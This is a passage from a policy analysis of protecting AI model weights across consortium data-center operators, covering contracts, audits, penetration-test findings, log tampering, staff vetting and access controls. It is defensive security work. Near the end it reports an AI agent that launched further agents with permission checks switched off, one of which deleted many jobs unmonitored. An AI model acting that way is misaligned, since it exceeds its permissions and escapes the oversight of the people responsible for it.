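The gain from stealing a model also varies greatly between operators. A company that only rents out machines would struggle to use or sell a stolen frontier model without attracting attention. A rival developer could study it privately to improve its own models, which would be more valuable and harder to detect. Some contracts for computing power already stop a provider from serving a customer's named competitors. A consortium could go further and exclude operators that build competing models, but it would lose several of the largest data center owners.

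Losing a customer can hurt an operator more than paying damages. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The risk of losing that revenue seems to give SpaceX a strong reason to honor its contract, but a much weaker one if it could easily find other customers, as it told the regulator in June. SpaceX had an interest in making that argument, and the deal has more than doubled since. A proven theft would probably drive away other customers too, so SpaceX may have more to lose from damage to its reputation than from Anthropic's departure alone.

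Penalties work better against carelessness than against theft, because an operator that neglects security gains only the money it saves. The $1 million measure from the earlier illustration lowers the yearly risk of theft by one percentage point. With $200 million at stake and a 30 percent chance that the developer can prove fault, skipping the measure adds $600,000 to the operator's expected penalty. That is less than the measure costs, so the operator still skips it. If better records raise the chance of proof to 60 percent, the added penalty rises to $1.2 million, and adopting the measure becomes the less expensive choice.

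### Collecting the money

Standard cloud contracts commonly limit the provider's liability to the previous 12 months of fees. For an operator whose contract is worth $20 million a year, that would cut the expected penalty in the illustration from $60 million to $6 million. Twelve months of fees at the rate Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX from December would be about $37 billion, although it is not public whether their agreements contain such a cap. Caps are therefore most dangerous with small operators. A developer should ask for a much higher limit for breaches of confidentiality and no limit for deliberate theft. It also needs the contract to list the loss of a model's commercial lead as recoverable, because standard terms often exclude lost profits.

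If an operator goes bankrupt, even an uncapped claim against it can be almost worthless. Companies that rent out AI chips often borrow against them, and lenders with a claim on specific assets are paid first. Suppose an operator owns chips worth $1 billion and owes $800 million against them, which leaves the $200 million in the illustration. If the chips lose a fifth of their value, nothing remains for the developer. The danger is greatest when credit is scarce. According to Stanciuc, Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that rely on AI data centers alone, though Musk was arguing that SpaceX was safer than its competitors.

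Bankruptcy also makes the other clauses harder to enforce. In the United States, a filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and courts usually refuse to enforce a clause that ends a contract just because one side has gone bankrupt. The contract should therefore let the developer remove its weights at earlier signs of trouble, such as a missed loan payment.

Insurance can put a solvent company behind the operator's promise to pay, but it has gaps that matter here. Insurers generally don't cover a company's own deliberate theft. Cyber policies usually pay for investigations, recovery and third-party claims, but often exclude the value of stolen intellectual property. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its standalone cyber policies to exclude certain severe state-backed attacks. Insurance also gives the operator less reason to be careful, unless the policy has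 a large deductible.

A letter of credit avoids some of these problems because a bank promises to pay the developer a fixed sum when specified conditions are met, such as an arbitrator's ruling, even if the operator is bankrupt. The letter costs the operator a fee and ties up some of its credit, so small operators may refuse or raise their prices. For a developer worried about a $1 billion loss, a guaranteed $200 million may still be worth more than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt operator.

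### Proving which operator leaked the weights

In an ordinary civil case, the developer has to show that a particular operator was more likely than not the source. If five operators held identical replicas and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 20 percent chance of being responsible. Even if the developer narrowed the list to two equally likely suspects, it could not meet that standard against either one.

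The training method can sometimes help the developer trace a stolen copy to the site it came from. When sites synchronise infrequently, their weights differ slightly between exchanges because each site trains on its own data. A copy taken between exchanges therefore matches only one site, which the developer could identify by repeating that site's training from the last shared version. A copy taken just after an exchange, or after training ends, is identical at every site and can't be traced this way. This problem mostly disappears when the model is split into shards, because each operator holds a different part.

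A developer could also mark each site's replica. The matrices that Long and colleagues use to make shards incompatible change the numbers in a model without changing its behaviour, so giving each site a different set would make every replica distinguishable. The developer would then need to convert the sites' updates before combining them, and a thief who knew about the marks could scramble them. The marks also help only if the developer can examine the stolen file, which a rival could keep on private machines.

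Contracts can make it easier to establish who is responsible for a leak by shifting the burden of proof to the operators. Each operator could agree to send its access records to the developer continuously, and to accept responsibility for a leak if its records for the relevant period are missing or altered, unless it can show that the weights came from elsewhere. This rule would pose little risk to careful operators, and it fits Varian's finding that those who fell below a required standard should pay. Splitting the cost of any leak among all five operators would compensate the developer, but it would make the four that were not at fault pay for the other's failure.

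### Employees and foreign states

An operator's technician hasn't signed the consortium agreement, but the developer can still sue a technician who steals a model under trade-secret law, and prosecutors can bring charges. However, the technician can rarely pay the damages. In 2020, a California court confirmed an award of $179 million to Google against Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on its self-driving cars, in a dispute over his employment agreements. He filed for bankruptcy the same day. Under the deterrence test, a technician with $500,000 in savings and a 30 percent chance of being caught faces an expected loss of $150,000, and a buyer could offer many times that for a frontier model.

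Prison is the more serious threat. US law allows up to 10 years for stealing a trade secret and up to 15 for doing so to benefit a foreign government. Prison may deter someone tempted by money, but it is less likely to deter someone who plans to leave the country or whose family is being threatened.

The contract can still affect how the employer behaves. Without a clear clause, an operator could argue that an employee who stole for personal gain was acting outside the job, and that it therefore owes nothing. If the operator has agreed to pay for anything its staff do with the access it gave them, it has a reason to choose and supervise them carefully.

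Foreign states are beyond the reach of almost any contract. An intelligence agency that steals the weights will not have signed one, and US courts can hear only limited kinds of lawsuits against foreign governments. A state could also order an operator on its territory to hand over the weights and keep quiet about it, and local law would override the operator's promise to the developer. After a state-backed theft, the developer's only realistic claim is against the operator, which will probably argue that the attack was beyond its control. Many contracts accept that excuse. The developer's contract should excuse the operator only if it had followed every agreed security measure. Otherwise, the operator could blame a foreign state for a theft that its own lapses made possible.

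## What audits and certificates detect

A contract can require an operator to lock its doors, update its software and keep its staff out of the developer's servers, but the developer is rarely on site to check. Most such customers rely on an outside auditor, who inspects the operator and issues a report or certificate. Coalfire's *AI Governance*, a web page from a company that sells such audits, lists several certificates that leading AI companies require from their suppliers by contract. How much a developer can learn from these documents depends on what the auditor examined, what period the audit covered, and who hired the auditor.

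### How an audit works

The operator first sets the scope, meaning the sites, systems and services that the auditor will examine. It also lists its controls, the safeguards it claims to have, such as a rule that a manager must approve every new entry badge. The auditor judges whether these controls would meet the chosen standard if staff followed them, then looks for evidence that staff do. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, instructs auditors to read policies and contracts, interview the responsible teams, request sample records of software changes, and check that someone followed up on earlier findings.

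Nobody can read every record at a large site, so auditors take samples. If staff break a rule in a share *d* of cases and the auditor picks *n* cases at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. With a sample of 25 records, for example, the chance is 93 percent if staff break the rule 10 percent of the time and 22 percent if they break it 1 percent of the time. If one technician made a single improper visit in a year with 10,000 recorded visits, the chance is 0.25 percent. Sampling therefore works well for finding sloppy habits but poorly for finding a theft, which may involve only one bad record.

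Audit findings also go out of date. For example, in November 2026 an operator might send a customer a report covering the year to December 2025. Operators often add a letter stating that nothing important has changed since then, but this is the operator's own statement, not the auditor's.

The operator normally chooses and pays the auditor. Plante Moran (2025), an accounting firm that sells these audits, says that one report can replace separate security questionnaires from many customers, and that an operator without a report may be rejected by a large customer's purchasing department. This arrangement spreads the cost of the audit across customers, but it also gives the operator a reason to prefer a narrow scope and an undemanding auditor. Professional rules and the need to protect its reputation give the auditor reasons to be rigorous.

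Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors hired by factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully. Security is harder to remeasure than emissions, but a consortium could copy the arrangement. The developer would choose the auditor, the operators would pay into a fund, and a second firm would repeat some of the checks.

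### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and hands-on testing

Companies that rent out AI clusters commonly advertise a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, but neither is equivalent to testing the machines.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | Hands-on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An accounting firm | A certification body | Security engineers |
| What they want to know | Do the operator's controls meet set criteria? | Does the operator have a working system for managing security risks? | Can a tester break in or find a known flaw? |
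| Main evidence | Records, settings and interviews | Risk assessments, records and interviews | The machines themselves |
| Time covered | One date (Type I) or a period of months (Type II) | Three years, with a smaller audit each year | The days of the test |
| What the customer sees | A detailed report, usually in confidence | A short certificate | A list of flaws, if the operator shares it |

A SOC 2 Type II report is the more useful of the two certificates to a developer, because it describes each control, how the auditor tested it and where it failed. But its scope can be narrower than customers expect. The criteria fall into five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and only security is compulsory. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025), which describes clusters that each serve one customer, lists a Type II report covering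 security and availability. The security category includes controls on access, so such a report is relevant to theft, but a developer would still want the confidentiality category, which adds criteria for protecting and destroying secret information.

An operator that leases its building can also leave the landlord's guards and locks out of the audit, as long as the report makes this clear. The developer would then need a second report from the landlord.

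To earn an ISO 27001 certificate, a company has to identify its information security risks, decide what to do about each one and review those decisions regularly. It may decide to accept a risk, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular safeguard exists. A developer should ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls that the company uses and those it has left out.

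Auditors may ask whether an operator commissions penetration tests, in which hired engineers attack the system, but they don't usually attack it themselves. vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*, a software vendor's copy of the criteria that SemiAnalysis uses to rate providers, lists certificates and penetration testing as separate items. Fluidstack's *Security built for high-stakes AI* also lists them separately and dates the company's penetration test to October 2024. That test would be weak evidence about any cluster the company has built since.

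### Standards written for other kinds of data center

Even a thorough auditor can only measure an operator against the chosen standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most widely used standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, work well in their intended settings but do not fit AI training. It identified six main gaps.

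| Gap | Why it matters at a training site |
|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | Conventional defences inspect traffic entering and leaving, while most training traffic stays on internal links with no inspection points |
| Management systems | An intruder who takes over one of these can spread through the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | The developer must trust code on many more chips and cards, and few vendors make them, so buyers have little leverage |
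| Checkpoints | Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but the standards do not cover its protection well enough |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the data rates, and stopping a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security | Outside classified sites, the standards rarely deal with signals that leak from equipment |

The checkpoint gap is especially serious for a consortium that uses replicas, because an operator might pass an audit while treating its copy of the model as ordinary customer data. Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the US government's controls for high-impact systems and adding rules for training clusters. Operators would restrict access to checkpoint storage, isolate the management network and prepare response plans for stolen weights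 and sabotaged runs. The survey covers sites with one owner and one customer. It examines the standards for those sites rather than the sites themselves, so it doesn't estimate how many operators lack these protections.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered SP 800-239, also finds that AI data centers lack established security standards. Guo and Tomlinson describe traditional audits as "point-in-time snapshots" that do not suit systems that change as often as AI models do. They want operators to log all data access automatically in real time, and to give customers continuous results on security and compliance.

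The draft describes a "trust dilemma" between users who want to keep their data private, model owners who want to protect their weights, and operators who want to protect their sites from malicious customers. In a consortium's training run, the developer is both the user and the model owner, so the dilemma is mainly between the developer and each operator. The operators also have to trust one another's networks. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic between sites that train a model together, but their example is Microsoft, which connects its own data centers with dedicated fibre. They don't discuss independent operators sharing a run.

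In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein observes that the NIST draft treats security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes what operators should do. Compliance is voluntary. The firm expects that the final version may be used in government procurement and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. A developer could then require all its operators to follow the same public document instead of negotiating separate rules with each.

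Guo and Tomlinson published the draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25, but no final version had appeared by early December. The draft makes basic recommendations rather than setting requirements that an operator could pass or fail, so certification against it is some way off. It also leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate project, so it offers little help with a technician who has a valid badge and a reason to open a server.

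### SemiAnalysis's tests of rented clusters

The most detailed public evidence of how secure operators are in practice comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 clusters that 25 providers had supplied for a rating exercise lasting about four months. They worked from a customer's position, comparing software versions with lists of known flaws, checking settings, and sometimes trying a flaw to confirm that it worked. They discovered no new flaws, and some of those they used had been public for more than three years.

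| Class of fault | What the testers found | What it gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control software | One provider ran several customers on the same machines, with software over two years out of date | Another customer's account |
| Shared monitoring | One provider's dashboards used a key that could read everyone's records | Logs and activity data for every customer |
| Internal network | Two clusters had missing or wrongly set security keys | 532 machine names and endpoints on one cluster, 80 machines on the other |
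| Containers | Several providers had not installed a published fix | Full control of the virtual machine underneath |
| Network cards | At least one server had an open path to the card's internal computer, in checks at only a handful of providers | The controls that keep customers apart |
| Management and storage networks | Some providers left these open or set permissions wrongly | Information about other customers |
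| Outdated software | Microsoft's Azure failed a driver check, and an unnamed provider failed all four version checks in one comparison | Known flaws that an attacker could try |

The fault in shared control software was the most serious. The provider had ignored the software maker's advice to give each customer separate machines, and several smaller mistakes made the problem worse. To avoid touching anyone else's data, the testers had the provider set up a second account for them, then showed they could run commands in one account from the other. A company on the same machines was selling the public access to AI models, and an attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts or alter the answers they received.

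The faults exposed information belonging to telecoms companies, universities, research institutions and AI labs, as well as the banks and the national intelligence agency with records on the shared monitoring system. Nanos and colleagues do not report seeing any customer's secret model weights.

The testers told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and allowed 90 days for repairs. No provider missed the deadline, though in some cases the testers had only the provider's written assurance that it had made the repair. The provider whose customers included the intelligence agency fixed its fault within a week. The one with shared control software took months and needed several reminders. When providers were slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. One provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften a published finding about visible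 machines. SemiAnalysis refused, but corrected the date of the test to November 2025. The finding appears to concern the cluster with 532 visible names and endpoints, so at least one of the faults predates the 2026 tests.

These results show that some providers had serious faults, but not how common those faults are. Nanos and colleagues name few of the providers and do not count how many had each fault. The sample wasn't random, and the providers knew that someone would rate their clusters. Some may have supplied their best machines, while at least one supplied a cluster it had not finished setting up. SemiAnalysis also sells research and consulting, and alarming findings attract subscribers. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that payments from clients do not influence the ratings.

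Flaws in the isolation between customers matter less to a developer that rents a whole cluster, although a shared monitoring system or internal network could still reveal when the developer is training and on how many chips. The most important findings for a consortium are about the operator's own access, such as a provider's key that opened every host on one cluster.

### Whether the failing providers held certificates

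Nanos and colleagues do not report which of the failing providers had certificates, but SemiAnalysis's ratings, which run from Platinum through Gold and Silver to Bronze, give some indication. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists the lack of basic credentials such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 among the problems that could put a provider below Bronze in the rounds before the 2026 tests. The provider that failed all four version checks was rated Bronze, so it probably had at least one of these credentials. Azure, then rated Gold, has both. The tiers of the providers with the shared control software and the shared monitoring system are not public.

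CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* cites the same two standards, and CoreWeave has SemiAnalysis's highest rating. A developer can't use these certificates to choose between a top-rated provider and one that fails basic version checks if both can hold them. The auditors may still have done their job properly, since a particular driver may have been outside the audit's scope, or the operator may have followed a written update procedure that was too slow. Only a handful of the tested providers had an automated system for tracking new security bulletins, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often.

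In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) moved Azure down to Silver and rated only 19 of the 77 reviewed providers Bronze or better. Those ratings depend on price, performance and reliability as well as security, so a developer concerned mainly about theft would need to see the security results separately.

### How long a fault stays open

The time between checks matters as much as their quality. Suppose each of ten operators develops a serious fault once every two years and fixes it at the next check. A fault that appears at a random time lasts, on average, half the interval between checks. With yearly audits, each operator is exposed for an average of six months in every 24, so an average of 2.5 operators are exposed at any time. With monthly scans, a fault lasts half a month on average, and the average number of exposed operators falls to about 0.2.

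Repairs also take time. If *n* operators each develop *r* faults a year, the checks are *T* years apart and each repair takes *D* years, the average number of open faults is:

*n* × *r* × (*T*/2 + *D*)

| Illustration: ten operators, one fault each every two years | Immediate repair | Repair takes a week | Repair takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Monthly scan | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
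| Daily scan | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Switching from monthly to daily scans achieves little if repairs take three months. The providers in the SemiAnalysis tests took anywhere from a week to several months to make repairs, so a consortium agreement should set a deadline for repairs as well as a schedule for checks. It should also let the developer remove its weights from a site that misses the deadline.

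The table's figures hold only if every check finds every serious fault. If yearly audits catch only half of the faults present, the average wait before a fault is found grows from 6 months to 18, and the ten operators have 7.5 open faults between them. Scans can detect an old driver or a missing network key, but not a guard who lets friends in without checking them. Finding that requires a visit, preferably unannounced, because an operator that knows the date can make sure staff follow the rules that day.

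A training run may also fit between two audits. If an auditor comes once a year on a date unrelated to training, a three-month run has a one in four chance of including the visit. The developer should have each site inspected just before it receives the weights and scanned throughout the run.

### Copying by someone who controls the logs

Even infrequent checks will eventually find most faults, because a fault stays in place until someone repairs it. But copying the weights may take only half an hour and leave the machine's files and software versions unchanged, so a scan the next morning would find nothing wrong.

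An auditor would have to find the theft in the records of who logged in, who opened a server and how much data left the site. But if the thief administers the logging system, they can switch off logging during the theft or delete the entries before the auditor takes a sample. A careful auditor might notice the gap, unless the thief has filled it with plausible entries. More frequent audits don't solve this, because the auditor would still be reading altered records.

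A developer can make this harder by collecting the records itself as they are created. When it rents a whole server, it runs the operating system and can send every login, restart and new program to its own storage within seconds, so deleting the local log afterwards doesn't remove the developer's copy. If each machine also reports at fixed intervals, switching off the log causes a gap in the reports that the developer can investigate. Attestation adds a kind of audit by the chip, which covers the software running on it but not what people do around it.

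Comparing records from different systems is more reliable than trusting any one of them. If a server restarts at 3 a.m. and the door records show nobody in the room, either someone restarted it remotely or the door records are wrong. A thief would have to falsify the server and door records consistently, which may require help from someone in another department.

The other advantage is speed. Copying the 2 TB model from the earlier illustration over a 10 Gbit/s link would take about 27 minutes. If an alarm led the developer to cut the connection within five minutes, the thief would have less than a fifth of the file. Even if a monthly scan could detect the transfer, it would run two weeks too late on average.

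Monitoring still depends on the operator's door readers, cameras and management controllers, and the operator's staff could alter the records before sending them. A probe attached to a memory module may produce no record, and monitoring network traffic wouldn't detect a thief who carries out a drive. The developer could install its own cameras and door sensors around its machines, but it would need the right to inspect that equipment.

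False alarms are a practical limit. If each of ten sites produced one a week, the developer would have 520 a year to investigate. At the 2 percent yearly risk per site assumed earlier, it would see roughly 2,800 false alarms for every year in which a theft occurred, and staff would soon be tempted to dismiss them. With replicas, the developer can suspend one site for a few hours without stopping the run, which makes it easier to take each alarm seriously.

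The monitoring system would be an attractive target because it would contain records from every site. The shared dashboards in the SemiAnalysis tests illustrate the risk of renting this service from one of the operators. A developer would do better to run its own monitoring system, which receives records but holds no passwords for the machines it monitors, and to use a separate system to disconnect sites.

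## Vetting staff and limiting what insiders can do

Audits and monitoring catch people who have already broken a rule. A consortium can also screen staff before giving them access, and arrange the work so that no one person can copy the weights. Screening is harder in a consortium than at a single company, because the developer didn't hire the operators' technicians and may never meet them.

### What screening involves

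An ordinary employment check confirms that applicants are who they say they are and may legally work. The employer contacts previous employers, verifies degrees and searches criminal records. For sensitive jobs it may also look at credit history, since people in debt have a reason to sell secrets. Such a check catches people with a false CV or a relevant conviction, but it doesn't detect bad intentions in someone with a clean record.

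A government security clearance goes further. In the United States, applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators compare the answers with records, and for top-secret access they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and past handling of secrets. Australia has four levels of clearance, from Baseline to Positive Vetting, and its vetting agencies judge applicants on a common set of risk factors (Australian Government, 2026).

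A company can't get security clearances for its staff just to protect its own commercial secrets. A government has to sponsor them, normally for work on its classified contracts. Governments can also check intelligence files that private investigators never see, so a developer that does its own vetting is less likely to spot someone with ties to a foreign intelligence service.

Checks also go out of date. The US used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearance about every five years and people with secret clearance about every ten. It has been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for changes. An arrest or a sudden large debt can then lead to a review much sooner. As far as local law allows, employers can also search their own data, for example for signs that staff are opening files unrelated to their work.

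The draft SL5 standard adapts these ideas for AI companies. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The requirements increase with each level, and a separate framework document defines the levels.

| | Lowest level | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references (SenL-4 and SenL-5) |
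| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of what they do on restricted systems |
| Obligations | Standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for people with custody of the model, and restrictions after they leave |
| Entering areas with protected information | Only with an escort | Without an escort at SenL-5, but never alone |

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme. They leave open whether it would be enough against the most capable states, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. A more immediate problem for a consortium is that operators could apply different standards if each one's security chief decides who qualifies for SenL-5. The developer would need to write one standard and keep the list of approved people itself.

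### How well vetting predicts betrayal

Much of the evidence comes from people who passed a government's checks and spied anyway. Katherine Herbig's studies for a US Defense Department research center cover Americans caught spying since 1947. Many held clearances, and few had taken the job in order to spy. Their motives included money, resentment and divided loyalties, and some began spying shortly after a personal crisis such as a divorce. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, more than 20 years after joining the agency, and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Cuba, by contrast, recruited Ana Montes before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and her background check missed it.

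Studies like these can't measure how well vetting works. They leave out spies who were never caught. They also leave out would-be spies whom vetting turned away, which may make vetting look less effective than it is. They also don't count the people who had the same debts or divorces and stayed loyal. Most people with such problems never betray anyone, so the problems are poor predictors of spying even if they are common among spies.

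Bunn and Sagan's *Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers not to assume that background checks will solve the insider problem. One reason is that criminals can force honest people to help. In 2004, robbers took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. Two officials had to cooperate to open the vault, so the gang held both men's families hostage. The guide also describes organisations that missed or excused obvious warning signs in trusted staff. It is a collection of failures, so it can't show how often vetting succeeds.

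The best-documented case of an insider stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. A few weeks later, a Chinese startup offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded an AI company in China while still working for Google. He pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which disguised where the material came from. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. Google found the earlier uploads only around the end of 2023, when it searched his network history. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

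A check in 2019 could hardly have revealed a job offer that came three years later. Continuous vetting of public records might have found the Chinese company, but Google's network records contained evidence of the uploads for more than a year. Ding took documents about chips and the software that runs Google's AI clusters. An insider can take out text like this a few pages at a time, whereas a copy of a frontier model's weights runs to terabytes. The case is therefore better evidence about vetting and slow detection than about how easily an insider could steal weights. An operator's senior engineers would know a lot about a training site's hardware and layout, and they could leak that in the same way.

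Developers already rely on other companies to vet people. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's report, describes roughly 50,000 people who worked with Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. It also describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic then cut off access within 90 minutes. It had neither vetted these contractors nor noticed what they were doing, although nobody took any weights and data labellers don't work in server rooms.

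### Why rare thieves are hard to screen out

Even a fairly good screen performs badly when almost everyone it examines is honest. Suppose 2,000 people across a consortium have access, and two of them would steal the weights if they could. Suppose also that the screen catches 60 percent of would-be thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

The vetting flags about 101 people, of whom about one is a thief. Each of the two thieves has a 40 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. Barring everyone flagged would remove a twentieth of the consortium's staff, nearly all of them honest. If the consortium instead clears most of them after a short interview, it may well clear the thief too.

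A committee of the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for polygraph tests in 2003. It assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a fairly accurate test. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, almost 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the 10 spies would pass.

Reducing the number of people with access does more to prevent theft than moderately improving the screening. The table is based on the assumption that the consortium limits access to 200 people without knowing who the thieves are.

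| Illustration | Honest people flagged | Chance that at least one thief has access |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people, no screen | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 people, screen catches 60% | 100 | 64% |
| 2,000 people, screen catches 90% | 100 | 19% |
| 200 people, no screen | 0 | 19% |
| 200 people, screen catches 60% | 10 | 8% |

Cutting the number of people with access by 90% is as effective here as screening out 90% of would-be thieves, and it can be done without accusing anyone. The real benefit would be smaller, because a determined thief will try to get one of the 200 positions that still have access.

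Screening everyone again a year later would cut the 64 percent to 29 percent and wrongly flag about 95 more people, if the second screen were independent of the first. The reduction would probably be smaller, because a thief who had a clean record the first time will probably still have one unless something in their life has changed.

Vetting is still useful. In the illustration, someone the screen flags is about 12 times as likely to be a thief as the average member of staff. That is a reasonable basis for monitoring them more closely or moving them to less sensitive work, but nowhere near enough to accuse them. Vetting may also deter some people from applying, which this kind of calculation doesn't capture.

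### Limits that apply to everyone

Other controls work without anyone judging who is trustworthy. The simplest is to give fewer people access, which matters more in a consortium because each operator adds its own staff. Access can also be temporary. The policy history published by Anthropic (2026) includes plans from October 2024 to remove standing access to model weights and to grant temporary access with only the permissions a task requires. If 200 people each needed access for ten hours a month, only about three would have it at any moment. Temporary access protects well against a hacker who steals someone's password, and it gives reviewers fewer sessions to examine. It is weaker against a dishonest employee, who can wait and misuse the access when it is granted.

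Two-person approval is meant to deal with that employee. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure inside one developer:

1. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason.
2. A second person approves or refuses the request when it arrives.
3. Permission expires automatically after a limited time.

This helps more if the system picks the second person at random. Two thieves who know each other will approve each other's requests if they can choose their approvers. If the system instead picks from the 2,000 people in the illustration, a thief has a 1 in 1,999 chance of getting the other thief. Random selection at the last moment also makes coercion harder, because a gang like the one in Belfast wouldn't know whose family to threaten.

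The approver also has to understand the request. Someone who handles 50 requests a day and knows little about the work will approve nearly all of them. If approvers let through 80 percent of bad requests, a thief who needs only one approval will probably succeed. The procedure also doesn't cover a technician who attaches a probe to a memory module without making a request, so the server room needs its own two-person rule.

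Separating duties means dividing a job so that no one person can both steal something and hide the theft. The technician who opens servers shouldn't control the cameras or the door records. An engineer who writes training code shouldn't be able to approve it, or to change the list of programs that may receive the key to the weights. This is difficult at small sites at night, when one person may be doing several jobs. A consortium can make it easier by having staff at another company take one of the roles remotely.

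Many people who work on a model also don't need its weights as a file. Anthropic's 2024 plans include research tools that let staff work without direct access to the weights. In the draft SL5 standard, the machines that hold the weights run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and AI-run research experiments take place elsewhere on the network. Such a narrow interface can still leak. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are each permitted. For example, an attacker might combine an approved program that reads a few weights for a routine check with another that writes numbers to a log. Today's AI chips have no defence against this. One possible remedy is hardware that verifies the sequence of tasks, which chip makers would have to build. The developer could instead combine operations into larger programs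 and verify that these leak nothing, but this would make its software more complicated.

Technicians' access should also be limited. Before a repair, the developer could move the work to another machine, delete the server's encryption keys, shut it down and then unlock the cabinet, so the technician would have no usable copy of the weights to steal. A dishonest technician could still plant a device to steal the weights once they were loaded again, so someone else would have to inspect the server before it rejoined the run.

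Decoys can help detect an insider who has started snooping. Anthropic's plans mention fake model weights that set off an alarm when someone accesses them. Honest staff have almost no reason to open such a file, so decoys should produce far fewer false alarms than screening staff for debts or foreign relatives. However, a thief who knows which files are real will avoid the decoys.

These limits have to cover AI agents too, because background checks can't screen software. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted many other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.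 If a person needs a colleague's approval to access the weights, an agent using that person's account should need it too.

### Who enforces the limits when staff have different employers

In a consortium, only the operator that employs a technician can discipline them. The developer can only refuse or withdraw the technician's access, whereas within one company the same managers can vet technicians, set the rules and dismiss anyone who breaks them.

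| Limit | Who can enforce it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the developer's machines | Developer, through its own login and key servers | The operator may get in through the management controller |
| Using the management controller | Operator, with the developer's approval if the contract requires it | The operator could act first and report later |
| Entering the server room | Operator, which runs the doors and guards | Its guards and technicians have the same boss |
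| Opening a cabinet | Both, if it has one lock for each company | Someone can force a lock, so it also needs an alarm |
| Background checks | The technician's employer | The developer may see only a certificate |
| Removing someone | The employer dismisses them, the developer cancels their access | The operator may have nobody to replace them |

In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, access approval and protection against insider threats. The requirement is sensible, but it isn't evidence that every partner meets it.

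The developer could station its own staff at each site instead of having operators exchange observers. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff after allowing for holidays and illness. Five sites would need about 25 staff, all of whom the developer would have to vet. Cameras that send pictures directly to the developer cost less, but a remote observer sees only what the camera shows and can't stop anyone.

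### Whether an operator's staff count as insiders

A developer's security policy may exclude some of these people altogether. In November 2025, a public dispute about this arose over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks from its models. The argument concerned the use of finished models in rented data centers, but it applies equally to training.

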